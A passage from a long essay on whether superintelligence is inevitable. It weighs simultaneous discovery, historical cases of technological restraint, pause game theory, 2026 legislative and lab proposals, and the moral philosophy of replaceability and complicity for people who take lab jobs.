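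These cases are good evidence that individual scientists are less indispensable than their reputations suggest. They say less about whether a given technology will appear, because both lists contain only discoveries that people did make, and made at least twice. To see how much that leaves out, imagine 1,000 blindfolded people who each grab at random for one of 1,000 apples on a tree, a comparison that the historian of science Derek de Solla Price made in 1963. If λ is the average number of people who reach for each apple, the chance that exactly k people pick a given apple is approximately:

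P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

With λ = 1, about 18% of the apples go to two people and 6% to three, a ratio of three to one. Merton's data are close to this, with 179 discoveries made by two people and 51 by three, a ratio of 3.5 to one. But with λ = 1, 37% of the apples go to one person and 37% to nobody. A long list of simultaneous discoveries is therefore compatible with people missing more than a third of what they could have found.

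That is an inference from the shape of the data, since nobody can count the discoveries that were never made, and other models might fit just as well. In Price's model, each picker also reaches only once, whereas a discovery that one generation misses is still there for the next. Even when somebody else would have made a discovery, it often would have taken a long time. In only about a fifth of Merton's cases did the separate discoveries fall within a year of one another, and in about a third the gap was ten years or more.

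For superintelligence, the discovery argument is in one way stronger than these lists suggest, because several rich companies are deliberately trying to build it. If λ were 5, the chance that none of them succeeded would be 0.7%, and if one team withdrew, it would rise only to 1.8%. But the calculation assumes that the teams succeed or fail independently. The labs buy the same chips, raise money from many of the same investors and mostly answer to the same governments. A law or a chip shortage could therefore hold all of them back at once, which could not have happened to Newton and Leibniz.

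### The completion conjecture and falling costs

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version of the general claim in "The Future of Humanity" (2009) and again in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). His technological completion conjecture is that, unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, humanity will obtain all the important basic capabilities that some possible technology could provide. He gives no date for this. In *Superintelligence*, he still argues for slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, since the order in which they arrive may matter even if they all arrive.

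The conjecture can be true without making restraint useless. If, for example, a worldwide ban on superintelligence had a 1% chance of collapsing in any given year, its chance of lasting 500 years would be under 1%, so somebody would almost certainly build the technology eventually. Yet the ban would last 100 years on average and have a 61% chance of surviving the first 50, by which time everyone now working at a lab would have retired.

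The companies' case that restraint would fail much sooner rests on cost and competition. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that superintelligence would be hard to stop because its benefits are tremendous, it gets cheaper to build every year, the number of actors building it is rising quickly, and it is "inherently part of the technological path we are on". They said that stopping it would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might not work. Yet they thought the world might be able to control the pace of development. Earlier on the same page, they suggested that companies or governments could agree to cap how fast AI capabilities grow each year, and that tracking computing power and energy use might make enforcement practical.

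Falling costs are a serious obstacle to a ban on advanced AI. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $350 million in a year and $16 million in four years, even if chips got no cheaper. A ban that at first had to cover a handful of companies would later have to cover hundreds. However, part of the fall in cost comes from research that the frontier labs do on their own computers, so costs would probably fall more slowly if those labs stopped.

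### Technologies that people left alone

Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher, has collected evidence on the other side and described the main cases in *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay for the legal website Verfassungsblog. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons even though an attempt at a treaty had failed. The physicist Edward Teller planned a ten-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, and nobody built it. Governments started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes, depending on how one counts, and abandoned most of them. Maas argues that people overlook such cases because unbuilt technologies leave few traces, and that when people do notice one, they tend to assume the technology would never have worked.

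Maas said his longer list had about 160 candidates, many of which needed much more investigation. Some look weak. For example, he attributes the decline of the early electric car to drivers who thought petrol engines more masculine, but poor batteries are at least as good an explanation. Maas's list also leaves out technologies that nobody managed to restrain, just as Merton's leaves out discoveries that nobody made, so it can't show how often restraint works.

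Nuclear weapons programmes provide the closest thing to a rate of restraint. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, and South Africa built some and dismantled them, so ten of the 31 to 38 states with programmes built the weapons. That restraint is impressive and has probably made the world much safer, but it limited the spread of a weapon that already existed. If one superintelligence could kill everyone, a world in which 70% of its potential builders hold back may be no safer than one in which none do, except that it has longer to prepare.

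Katja Grace's 2022 essay "Let's think about slowing down AI" gives more ordinary examples of technologies being delayed. American regulators stopped human trials of vaccines against group A streptococcus from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium kills around 500,000 people a year. Biologists agreed in the 1970s to suspend some experiments that combined the DNA of different organisms, then resumed them under rules. Grace argues that valuable technologies are routinely held up, often without a conspiracy or world government. Her cases mostly show people slowing technologies down, so they support delaying AI better than they support banning it permanently.

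Human reproductive cloning is perhaps the clearest example of lasting restraint. In 1996 Scottish scientists produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, after 277 attempts. Many observers expected a cloned baby within a few years. In 2002 a company linked to a religious movement claimed to have produced one but never offered proof. Dozens of countries banned human reproductive cloning, and in 2005 the UN General Assembly adopted a nonbinding declaration against human cloning. The United States still has no federal law that specifically forbids it. In 2018 Chinese scientists announced two cloned monkeys, the survivors of 79 embryos implanted in 21 surrogate mothers, which showed that the technical barrier in primates could be overcome. Even so, 30 years after Dolly there is no confirmed human clone.

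The world has avoided human cloning without enforcing a worldwide treaty. The attempt would be dangerous for mother and child, most doctors and the public find the idea repugnant, and a scientist who tried it would risk their career. Hardly anyone stands to gain much either, since infertile couples have other options and a country with clones has no advantage over one without. Restraint has held up less well for editing the genes of embryos, which might be more valuable. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited twins in 2018 and went to prison for it. But no other scientist has publicly followed him, which is a counterexample to the idea that once one person breaks a norm, everyone else must hurry to catch up.

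Soviet biological weapons are the standard example of restraint failing. The United States renounced such weapons in 1969, and in 1972 both countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no system of inspections. Soon afterwards the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes that secretly developed weapons under cover of civilian research. Biopreparat and its military counterparts employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and officials blamed bad meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after one of its senior scientists defected in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

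A large state hid a forbidden programme for about two decades while remaining a party to the treaty, which supports the fear, common in the AI industry, that a rival would secretly break an agreement. But the United States kept to its decision to stop, and it did not end up weaker because it had other weapons that deterred attack. If superintelligence gave its first owner a decisive advantage, the side that kept an agreement would lose much more by its restraint.

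### How AI compares

Four features seem to matter most in these histories.

| Technology | Detection | Cost | Who could do it | Value to a state or company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Easy to attempt in secret | Low | Many fertility and animal-cloning laboratories | Almost none |
| Biological weapons | Hard, since weapons plants resemble vaccine plants | Moderate | Dozens of states | Uncertain, since germs are hard to aim |
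| Nuclear weapons | Fairly easy for reactors, enrichment plants and tests | Billions of dollars | Dozens of industrial states | Very high |
| Frontier AI | Easy for large data centres, hard for research and smaller experiments | Billions of dollars at the frontier, falling for any given capability | A handful of companies, mostly in the United States and China | Very high, both military and commercial |

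Frontier AI looks most like nuclear weapons in their first decades in its cost and the number of actors able to build it, but its supply chain has a narrower bottleneck. Nvidia designs most of the chips that train the largest models, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all the most advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines TSMC needs. A few governments acting together could count and restrict new chips, which they could not have done with bacteria, but they could not easily tell what the chips already in use are computing.

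Amodei relies on this bottleneck. Although he calls slowing AI untenable, he argues in the same essay that denying authoritarian states chips and chipmaking equipment could hold them back "for a few years". Democratic countries could then use their lead to build AI more carefully. He doesn't think the controls could work for longer, because other countries will learn to make their own chips. In effect, he believes that somebody will eventually build powerful AI and proposes a policy for deciding who does and when.

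AI's commercial value makes it a harder case for restraint than any of the others. Maas found that countries tended to drop a technology voluntarily when it took a long time to build, had an uncertain payoff and made no money along the way. Nuclear-powered aircraft fit that pattern. AI earns money at every stage, and the revenue from each better model funds the next. Maas also thinks AI lacks many of the features that helped governments agree to ban weapons. He concludes only that people should be less pessimistic about restraint than they usually are, which seems about right. The history gives little reason to expect the world to give up superintelligence altogether, but it suggests that delays of several years are fairly ordinary.

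### When believing it makes it so

Inevitability may depend partly on what AI developers expect of each other, though all of these comparisons treat it as a fact about technology. If each company or country continues because it expects the others to, they all continue, and their expectations prove correct.

Consider two actors who each choose whether to pause or continue, with these invented payoffs for the actor making the choice.

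| This actor's choice | The other pauses | The other continues |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 4 | 0 |
| Continue | 3 | 2 |

If both pause, each gets 4, and neither wants to switch and get 3. If both continue, each gets 2, and neither wants to pause alone and get 0. Both outcomes are therefore stable, and which one happens depends on what each side expects. Let p be the probability that the other pauses. Pausing is worth 4p on average, and continuing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Pausing is better only if p is above two thirds. Two actors who each think the other is 50% likely to pause will both continue, although each would be better off if both paused. Game theorists call this a stag hunt.

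If continuing while the other pauses were worth 5 instead of 3, this would be a prisoner's dilemma, and expecting the other side to pause would not help. The payoffs would have to change. A penalty of 1.5 for continuing would lower the payoff for continuing alone from 5 to 3.5 and the payoff when both continue from 2 to 0.5, so mutual pausing and mutual continuing would both be stable again. A penalty above 2 would make pausing the best choice whatever the other side did.

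The danger of the technology works like a penalty too. Suppose an actor in the prisoner's dilemma believes that continuing carries a 40% chance of destroying everyone, itself included, and counts that outcome as 0. Its payoff for continuing falls from 5 to 3 if the other actor pauses, and from 2 to 1.2 if both continue, so pausing together becomes stable. Whether the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma therefore depends partly on how much danger their leaders see and whether they think their own company would escape it. If the leaders believed their most alarming statements, the labs would be closer to a stag hunt, where an announcement that others trusted could be enough to bring about a joint pause.

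The history of Soviet weapons provides some evidence of this. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were secretly continuing too, and that he changed his mind only after visiting American sites in 1991. An expectation can also hold a technology back. Maas cites mechanised sawmills, which English investors neglected for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them.

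Something similar may apply to engineers. *If Anyone Builds It* describes lab staff who openly reason that a reckless race will happen anyway, so they may as well join in and have some fun. One person who reasons this way hardly changes anything, but if several thousand do, they supply much of the labour that makes the prediction come true. The historians of technology Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, quoted in Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026), wrote that technology may not drive history, but "the fact that influential people believe that it does ...".

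There are limits to how far expectations can change. AI would still be valuable if nobody thought it inevitable, and a lab that wrongly expected its rivals to stop could lose a great deal. Rivals also need reasons to believe one another. When Anthropic argued in June 2026 for slowing frontier research, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that the company had reportedly filed for a stock market listing days earlier. If readers in Shanghai suspect a commercial motive, an American promise to slow down may do little to change what Chinese labs expect.

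### Attempts to slow or ban superintelligence

On 3 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. In March he had drafted a bill to stop construction of new data centres until Congress passed safeguards.

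According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the new bill would pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department was fully staffed and had written safety rules. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune the systems it covers. The bill would also permanently ban AI that surpasses human abilities across most fields, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. People who recklessly broke some of the bill's provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years. According to Sanders's Senate office in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the United States would also seek international agreements and use export controls to stop anyone else from building superintelligence.

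The pause would cover systems well below today's frontier. The House version generally covers any system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold that the head of the new department would adjust each year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about twice that much to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of that year, does very roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second in training, so 10,000 of them would reach the threshold in about a month. At $2 per chip per hour, renting them would cost around $14 million. A threshold this low would be harder to evade through more efficient training, but it would also bind many more companies.

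The ban is hard to define. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, Sanders and Casar include systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and a prosecutor could argue that some current models already do. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* notes that regulators would have to decide when improvements across many abilities had gone too far. It also raises the objection that companies abroad might continue. If the best Chinese models are about seven months behind, as Epoch AI estimated, an American ban with no foreign equivalent might delay superintelligence by only about that long.

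Some lab employees support the bill anyway. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, who thinks the most likely outcome on the current path is "an existential catastrophe for humanity". His position shows that someone can work at a frontier lab without believing that its product is inevitable. Cappelletti considered the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, and neither version got past referral to a committee that autumn.

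The companies' leaders have meanwhile moved towards limits of their own. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree not to cross common capability thresholds until they can understand and monitor their models better. Bloomberg's *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that he suggested basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, but did not say where the first should be. Eight days later Altman and Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gave up human control, as Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports. Three years earlier they had called superintelligence part of the technological path. Their new position is conditional and lets OpenAI continue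 for now, but it makes sense only if not building superintelligence is an option.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a law on the same day, 30 November. He wants compulsory risk assessments, testing and outside evaluators inside the labs, and speed limits to prevent AI systems from fully taking over the work of improving AI. One possible speed limit is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). If each generation would otherwise take four months and no useful work could be done during the wait, the cycle would be 50 to 75% longer. The effect would be smaller in practice because staff could prepare the next training run in the meantime.

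Amodei also said that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the sceptical newsletter Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or can check the new one. It accepts that Anthropic moved something, because the company had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement could bring legal trouble. The disclosure is therefore better evidence than most corporate promises, but the delay is still only a matter of weeks.

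Casar replied to Amodei that laws are better than blog posts and that Congress must ban AI too powerful for people to control. Amodei is unlikely to agree, because the fear that rivals would carry on is not his only objection to a halt.

Less has happened internationally. In June OpenAI joined Anthropic in supporting some form of coordinated slowdown, and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* quotes OpenAI as wanting a body that could make "slowing frontier development" possible when needed. In September the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, but the agreement does not limit what either country may build.

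By early December no country had enacted a ban on superintelligence, and Congress had not passed the Sanders-Casar bill or a law like the one Amodei wants. Unfinished bills lapse when a new Congress begins in January, and Sanders says he will reintroduce his then. The Democrats' gains in the November elections improve the bill's chances of a hearing. But President Trump opposes broad restrictions, and overriding a veto would take two thirds of both the House and the Senate.

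## If refusing changes nothing, is taking part still wrong?

Suppose an engineer has good reason to believe that if they turned down a job at a frontier lab, the lab would hire someone just as able within a week, and superintelligence would arrive on about the same day. Many people feel that taking the job would still be wrong. Moral philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether that feeling is right, mostly using examples about weapons, votes and food.

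### The chemist and his keener rival

Bernard Williams describes a chemist named George in his half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (Smart and Williams, 1973), where he argues against the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart. George has just finished a doctorate and can't find work. His health is poor, he has small children, and his wife has to support the family, which strains them all. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that the job and the laboratory will still exist if George refuses. The post would go to a contemporary of George's who has no such scruples and would probably pursue the research with more zeal. He admits that he wants George to have the post partly because this other man alarms him.

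Williams has removed the doubts about replacement that arise in real cases. The laboratory will certainly fill the post and the replacement will do more harm, so joining has a positive impact. Utilitarians, who judge an act by its effect on everyone's well-being, counted equally, would tell George to take the job. Williams complains that they would find the answer obvious.

Williams objects to what he calls negative responsibility. Utilitarianism is a form of consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter. If that view is right, people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do, so if George refuses, he must answer for the extra research his rival would carry out. George should therefore join because his rival is keen, but would have to refuse if the rival were lazy. Williams thinks it absurd to expect someone to set aside a conviction he has built his life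 around whenever other people's plans change which choice has the best outcome. That would make him "a channel between the input of everyone's projects" and the best available result. Williams calls this an attack on George's integrity, by which he means the connection between a person's actions and the convictions behind them, not honesty.

Williams doesn't think integrity always outweighs consequences. In his second example, a captain is about to have twenty captives shot as a warning to protesters. He offers Jim, a passing visitor, the chance to shoot one of them, and promises to free the rest if he does. Williams supposes that the utilitarian is probably right about Jim and wrong about George. He doesn't fully explain the difference, but suggests it may matter that the captives are actual people in front of Jim. That suggestion is hard to apply to lab work, because nearly all the people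 at risk are alive today, as the captives are, but none of them is in front of the engineer.

Utilitarians usually answer that George is being squeamish at other people's expense. Williams expected this and replied that they are asking George to treat his reluctance as an unpleasant sensation, when for George it expresses a judgment that the work is wrong.

Jonathan Glover wasn't satisfied with the reply. In "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975), he pointed out that people often examine a strong moral feeling, find that it doesn't fit their other beliefs, and drop it without losing their integrity. An atheist whose parents took him to church every week may feel guilty for lying in bed on a Sunday, but he is right to ignore the feeling. So even if George's reluctance is a judgment, he still has to ask whether it is a good one.

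Williams's argument from integrity also applies to fewer people in AI than one might expect. George opposed chemical weapons before anybody offered him a job. An engineer who has always wanted to build intelligent machines, and has lately come to fear them, has convictions both for and against the work. Someone like Joe Carlsmith, who has spent years thinking about how powerful AI should behave, could say that his convictions led him to the job at Anthropic. Williams gives people a reason to refuse if their deepest commitments rule the work out, but he gives everyone else much less reason.

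### Bandits and beans

Glover noticed that the "someone else" excuse would also cover working as a hired killer or a gas chamber attendant, since somebody can always be found to do those jobs. Hardly anyone accepts that. But he thought the excuse was very hard to refute for people who judge acts mainly by their consequences, and he broadly agreed with their approach.

He separated it from another excuse, that one person's contribution is too small to matter. To test this second excuse, he imagined 100 hungry, armed bandits raiding a village where 100 people are eating lunch. Each bandit takes one villager's meal. The next week they plan another raid but begin to have moral doubts. Each plate holds 100 beans, and nobody can notice the loss of a single bean, so one bandit proposes that each of them take one bean from every plate. They do this, and the villagers again lose their whole lunch,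 but the bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm", in the English text quoted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013).

Since the second raid is as bad as the first, Glover proposed a principle of divisibility. When harm comes in degrees and 100 similar acts add up to a noticeable harm, each act causes a hundredth of it. His example is a household that leaves its heater on during a power shortage and so lengthens everybody's blackout by perhaps a hundredth of a second. The principle doesn't apply to elections, where one more vote for a candidate with a comfortable majority adds nothing.

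Speeding up AI looks more like the heater case than the voting case. If 5,000 researchers together bring superintelligence forward by a year, each brings it forward by an hour and three quarters on average. Nobody would notice so small a difference, but it still counts on Glover's principle, so an engineer can't excuse taking a job merely because many others work in the field.

Divisibility doesn't answer the "someone else" excuse, though. If another hungry bandit is waiting outside the village to replace anyone who goes home, the villagers lose the same lunch whether or not a particular bandit takes part. One common response is to ask what would happen if everybody did the same thing. Glover thought little of it because of an argument by the philosopher David Lyons, who held that the question has to include everything relevant about the act. For chemical weapons, the question then becomes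 what would happen if every qualified scientist took a job working on them whenever an equally qualified person would otherwise take it, and the answer is that nothing would change.

That answer depends on why the others are willing. If five chemists dislike the work, and each would take the post only because another of them otherwise would, then all five could refuse and the post would stay empty. Each is right that another would take it, but only because the others reason the same way. Some philosophers have tried to fix the question by leaving out what other people would do. Glover objected that this can be disastrous, since a country that ignored how its rivals would respond might disarm alone and be destroyed.

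Glover put more trust in a full count of the consequences, including the ones people tend to forget. A scientist who turns down the weapons job may look for more useful research, while the other applicants probably don't choose their work by its usefulness. Taking the job makes the field somewhat more respectable among colleagues, and refusing on principle slightly improves the moral climate of science. The person who refuses can also campaign against such work without looking like a hypocrite. Glover was particularly doubtful about a scientist who takes the job and plans to do it slowly, because constant deception in one part of life tends to spread to others, and self-disgust can wear down a person's ability to act morally at all.

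He conceded that these effects won't always settle the matter. A scientist with no influence, a large family and little prospect of other work might be right to take the weapons job. George nearly fits this description, but hardly any frontier AI engineers do, since people who can get an offer from a leading lab can usually earn a good living elsewhere.

Glover also considered people who would refuse whatever the consequences. In his Nobel lecture, Alexander Solzhenitsyn said that lies may come into the world and even rule it, but not through him. Glover rejected this as a principle for choosing between acts, because others may suffer when someone keeps their own hands clean. He compared it to a story in *The Brothers Karamazov* in which an angel is pulling a wicked old woman out of a lake of fire by an onion, the only thing she ever gave away. When other sinners grab hold of her, she kicks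 them off, saying that the onion is hers, and it breaks. Glover still admired Solzhenitsyn, and thought that people confuse admiring someone's character with agreeing about what they should do.

### Two fatal shots

Each of Glover's bandits takes some beans. Parfit (1984) considers a harder case in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons*. Two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. If either person had held fire, the man would still have died. Measured by counterfactual impact, neither of them did any harm, even though together they killed him.

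Parfit concluded that an act that makes nobody worse off can still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm somebody. He defined the group that did the harm as the smallest group whose members could have prevented it by all acting differently. In this case, that group is the two gunmen and excludes any bystanders.

Both gunmen fired, whereas the runner-up for an engineer's job has only applied. A closer comparison is a gunman who fires while a second waits with a loaded gun, ready to shoot if the first doesn't. The first man alone couldn't have saved the victim by holding fire, so the smallest group that could have prevented the death includes the second man, who never fired. It seems odd to say the two men killed the victim together. Most people would say the first man killed him and the second was prepared to. 80,000 Hours used a similar example when it backed away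 from the replaceability argument in 2015. If a hitman is about to shoot someone, it's still wrong to shoot the victim just before he does, and most non-consequentialist moral theories support that judgment. The intuition that replaceability is no excuse is strong in this case, but Parfit's principle doesn't obviously explain it.

The principle also becomes less precise as the number of people grows. Suppose a lab has 3,000 technical staff, can't replace them, and would stall if 1,000 left. Any 1,000 would do, so no single group is the one that could stop it. A natural fix is to say that taking part is wrong for anyone who belongs to at least one such group, which would cover all 3,000.

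That still assumes the staff are doing harm together. If they all left and a more dangerous company took the lab's place, their work might be making the world safer, and the principle wouldn't condemn it. The harmful set of acts would then be the work of all the frontier labs. On this reading, "someone else will build it" means only that the group is larger than one company, and everybody in it remains a member.

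Parfit accepted replaceability reasoning when the work is good. In his example, a hundred miners are trapped, and four people can save them by standing on a platform to raise a lift. If one of the four went elsewhere and saved ten other people alone, a fifth person would take their place. Parfit thought the rescuer should save the ten, even though each rescuer's equal share of the hundred miners would be 25 lives. By the same reasoning, a safety researcher should choose a nonprofit over a lab if the lab could easily replace them and nobody else would do the work at the nonprofit.

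### One chance in 25

Many consequentialists want to keep the idea that an act is wrong only if it makes things worse. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, argues that they can. His main example is a shopper who thinks a factory-farmed chicken suffers more than its meat is worth, but reasons that the chicken on the counter is already dead and the shop won't notice one sale.

Suppose the butcher orders a new crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. Twenty-four purchases out of 25 then change nothing, and the other one causes farmers to raise and kill 25 more birds. A shopper who doesn't know which purchase is which should expect:

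(1/25) × 25 = 1 chicken

The expected harm is therefore the same as if the butcher had a bird killed to order. If the crate held 144 chickens, each purchase would have a 1 in 144 chance of triggering an order for 144 birds, so the expected harm would still be one chicken killed.

Kagan adds a correction that matters for hiring too. Whether a purchase makes a difference depends on the day's total, not the shopper's place in the queue. When exactly 50 chickens are sold, the butcher would have ordered one crate fewer had any one of the 50 buyers not bought. When the total is 67, no buyer made a difference, including the one whose purchase set off the second order, because the next customer would have set it off instead. For a shopper who doesn't know the total, the chance that it is a multiple of 25 is 1 in 25, so the expected harm is the same.

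The result depends on the shopper not knowing how many other chickens will be sold. Kagan imagines a call from the "Friends of Chicken Consumption", who prove to the shopper that exactly 66 others will be sold that day. The shopper now knows that buying one will cause no extra suffering. Kagan accepts that a consequentialist then has no objection to the purchase, unless it has some other effect, such as encouraging other people to eat chicken.

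He also denies that any harm is made up entirely of steps too small to feel. In an example he adapts from Parfit, a torture machine has 1,000 switches, each of which apparently raises the current too little for the victim to notice. The victim says he isn't in pain when no switches are on and says he is when all of them are. His answer must change somewhere in between, so Kagan concludes that at least one switch makes a difference the victim can feel. Anyone who flips a switch therefore runs some risk of flipping that one.

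Mark Budolfson replied in "The Inefficacy Objection to Consequentialism" (2019) that Kagan has confused the average effect of a purchase with the effect of one more purchase. Shops throw away unsold meat and managers order out of habit, so a small fall in sales may not change how much farms produce. If a purchase had only one chance in 1,000 of causing an extra order of 25 chickens, the expected harm would be a fortieth of a chicken. Kagan's defenders can answer that sales and production do move together over time, so if most purchases have an expected effect of less than one chicken, a few must have an expected effect of more than one. That is true across all purchases, but a shopper may have good reason to think that theirs isn't one of the few.

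Julia Nefsky's reply, "Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm", challenged the claim that every such case contains a trigger. Pain has vague boundaries, so there may be no particular switch at which discomfort becomes pain, just as no particular grain turns some sand into a heap. A change in the victim's answer needn't mark a change in what he feels. In a later paper she suggested that an act can help bring about an outcome without making a difference, provided it was still possible for the outcome to fail for lack of such acts. On her account, whether the field could ever run short of willing people matters more to someone with a job offer than whether that particular job would go unfilled.

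### What one hire can be expected to change

Hiring works much like the butcher's orders, with the queue of applicants providing the slack. The economists' net addition averages over the many refusals that change nothing and the few that change a lot, so it already accounts for Kagan's argument. An engineer who knew for certain that the lab had a fixed number of posts and hundreds of equally good people waiting would be in the same position as the shopper after the phone call, and Kagan's argument would give them no reason to refuse.

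Real applicants know much less, and the stakes are so high that a small chance can matter a great deal. Take some invented numbers. An engineer thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing all eight billion people, which is 800 million expected deaths. If 5,000 people do the capabilities work, an equal share would be 160,000 expected deaths each. But Budolfson's objection applies with full force here. Half as many researchers might build nearly the same system a year or two later, so one more researcher probably adds far less than an equal share. Suppose the real addition is 1% of it, and that the lab is 90% likely to fill the post anyway with somebody equally careful. The engineer's expected contribution is then:

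160,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 160 deaths

Few people would take an ordinary job on those terms. But the result depends on its inputs, and nobody has measured the 1%. The same multiplication applies to expected benefits, so someone who thinks faster AI would save more lives than it endangers gets a positive answer. The answer can also become positive if the replacement would be noticeably more reckless, as it does for George.

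### The case for a controversial career

William MacAskill's 2014 paper about Sophie is the best-known philosophical defence of taking a harmful job to give much of the salary away. He argues that replaceability excuses most of the harm, but that the donations still count because the other candidate would almost certainly have kept the money. 80,000 Hours still defended the point about donations after apologising for the rest of the argument, on the ground that very few people give away 30% or more of their income.

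GiveWell estimates that some charities save a life for about $5,000, so somebody on a $500,000 lab salary who gave them half would save about 50 people a year. Over four years that is about 200 lives, slightly more than the 160 expected deaths above. But if one more researcher added 10% of an equal share of the risk instead of 1%, the expected deaths would be 1,600, about eight times the number of lives saved.

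MacAskill also had to answer people who think doing harm is wrong in itself, whatever good comes of it. He replied that Sophie makes nobody worse off by joining the petrochemical company. This relies on defining harm as making people worse off than they would otherwise have been, and by that definition neither of Parfit's gunmen harmed their victim. A defender of Sophie can reply that the gunmen meant to kill, whereas she regrets the pollution and contributes only a tiny part of it. That may well be the right distinction, but then her intentions and the size of her contribution matter as well as replaceability.

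MacAskill later became more cautious. In a 2017 article for 80,000 Hours, he and Benjamin Todd advised that taking a job that does serious direct harm is nearly always a mistake, even if the overall benefits seem greater. Few lab employees could use the original argument, because it also requires them to do something with the job that the next candidate would not, and most people with large salaries spend or save the money.

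### Responsibility without making a difference

Other philosophers think it is a mistake to look for the difference each participant makes. Christopher Kutz's *Complicity* (2000) discusses the Allied bombing of Dresden in February 1945. More than a thousand aircraft took part over three days, and the city would still have burned if any one of them had been absent. Kutz nevertheless holds the airmen accountable, because in his view people who intentionally take part in a joint wrong are accountable for what the group did, not only for what they added to it.

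An engineer who works on capabilities clearly takes part in this sense, because they mean to help the lab build the most powerful model it can. But the Dresden crews meant to burn the city, whereas no lab means to cause a catastrophe. Kutz's account fits AI more easily if the wrong is taking the risk. A lab that thinks its product might kill everyone is exposing eight billion people to that danger without asking them, and its engineers knowingly help. Someone who thinks the risk is small or justified will not accept that there is any wrong to be complicit in.

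Chiara Lepora, a doctor and ethicist, and the philosopher Robert Goodin tie complicity more closely to causation in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). They argue that a contribution counts if events could have gone in a way that made the wrong depend on it, even if someone else would in fact have stepped in. The amount of blame depends on how bad the wrong is, how freely and knowingly the person contributed, and how central the contribution was, and it is greater for people who share the wrongdoer's purpose.

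By these standards, a senior engineer who designs training runs is much more complicit than a lab's accountant, and the accountant is more complicit than somebody who pays for a chatbot. The prospect of a replacement has little effect on how complicit any of them is. Treating complicity as a matter of degree avoids an awkward result of Kutz's principle, which can seem to make even the least important participant responsible for what the whole group does.

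Lepora and Goodin also think that complicity can be the right choice. After the Rwandan genocide in 1994, aid agencies fed and treated refugees in camps that the organisers of the killing controlled, and the organisers took some of the supplies. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières left that November, while other sections stayed into 1995. On this view, the doctors who stayed were complicit but may still have been right, if they did enough good that nobody else would have done. Many lab safety researchers could describe their position the same way. They would have to admit some responsibility for what the lab does and then show that their work outweighs it, which they can't do from complicity theory alone.

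These accounts show that being replaceable doesn't remove a person's responsibility, which is a good answer to Hinton's "normal excuse". But they are limited as a guide to action, because they don't show that George should refuse. If the rival would really do much more harm, George may have to choose between being somewhat complicit and letting something worse happen.

### Is there a rule against building it?

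80,000 Hours raises the common-sense objection that people shouldn't do work they think is harmful, even if someone else would do it. It also suggests a rule of thumb: until somebody knows how to build world-transforming AI safely, avoid work whose main effect is to speed up progress towards it. It thinks the rule applies in many cases but isn't always decisive, and it acknowledges that some people would never make an exception.

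A long online dispute about Anthropic was over whether the rule against building a doomsday machine can have exceptions. A critic of the labs argued that they are building one, and that the rule is as plain as the rule against murder. Even if several gangs are planning to kill a man, the critic said, nobody else may try to kill him in a way that is slightly less likely to succeed. The critic also compared the labs to political factions whose supporters want a genocide, and thought that founding another such faction with wiser leaders would be no better. In the critic's view, an official in one of them would share the blame even if he only did paperwork.

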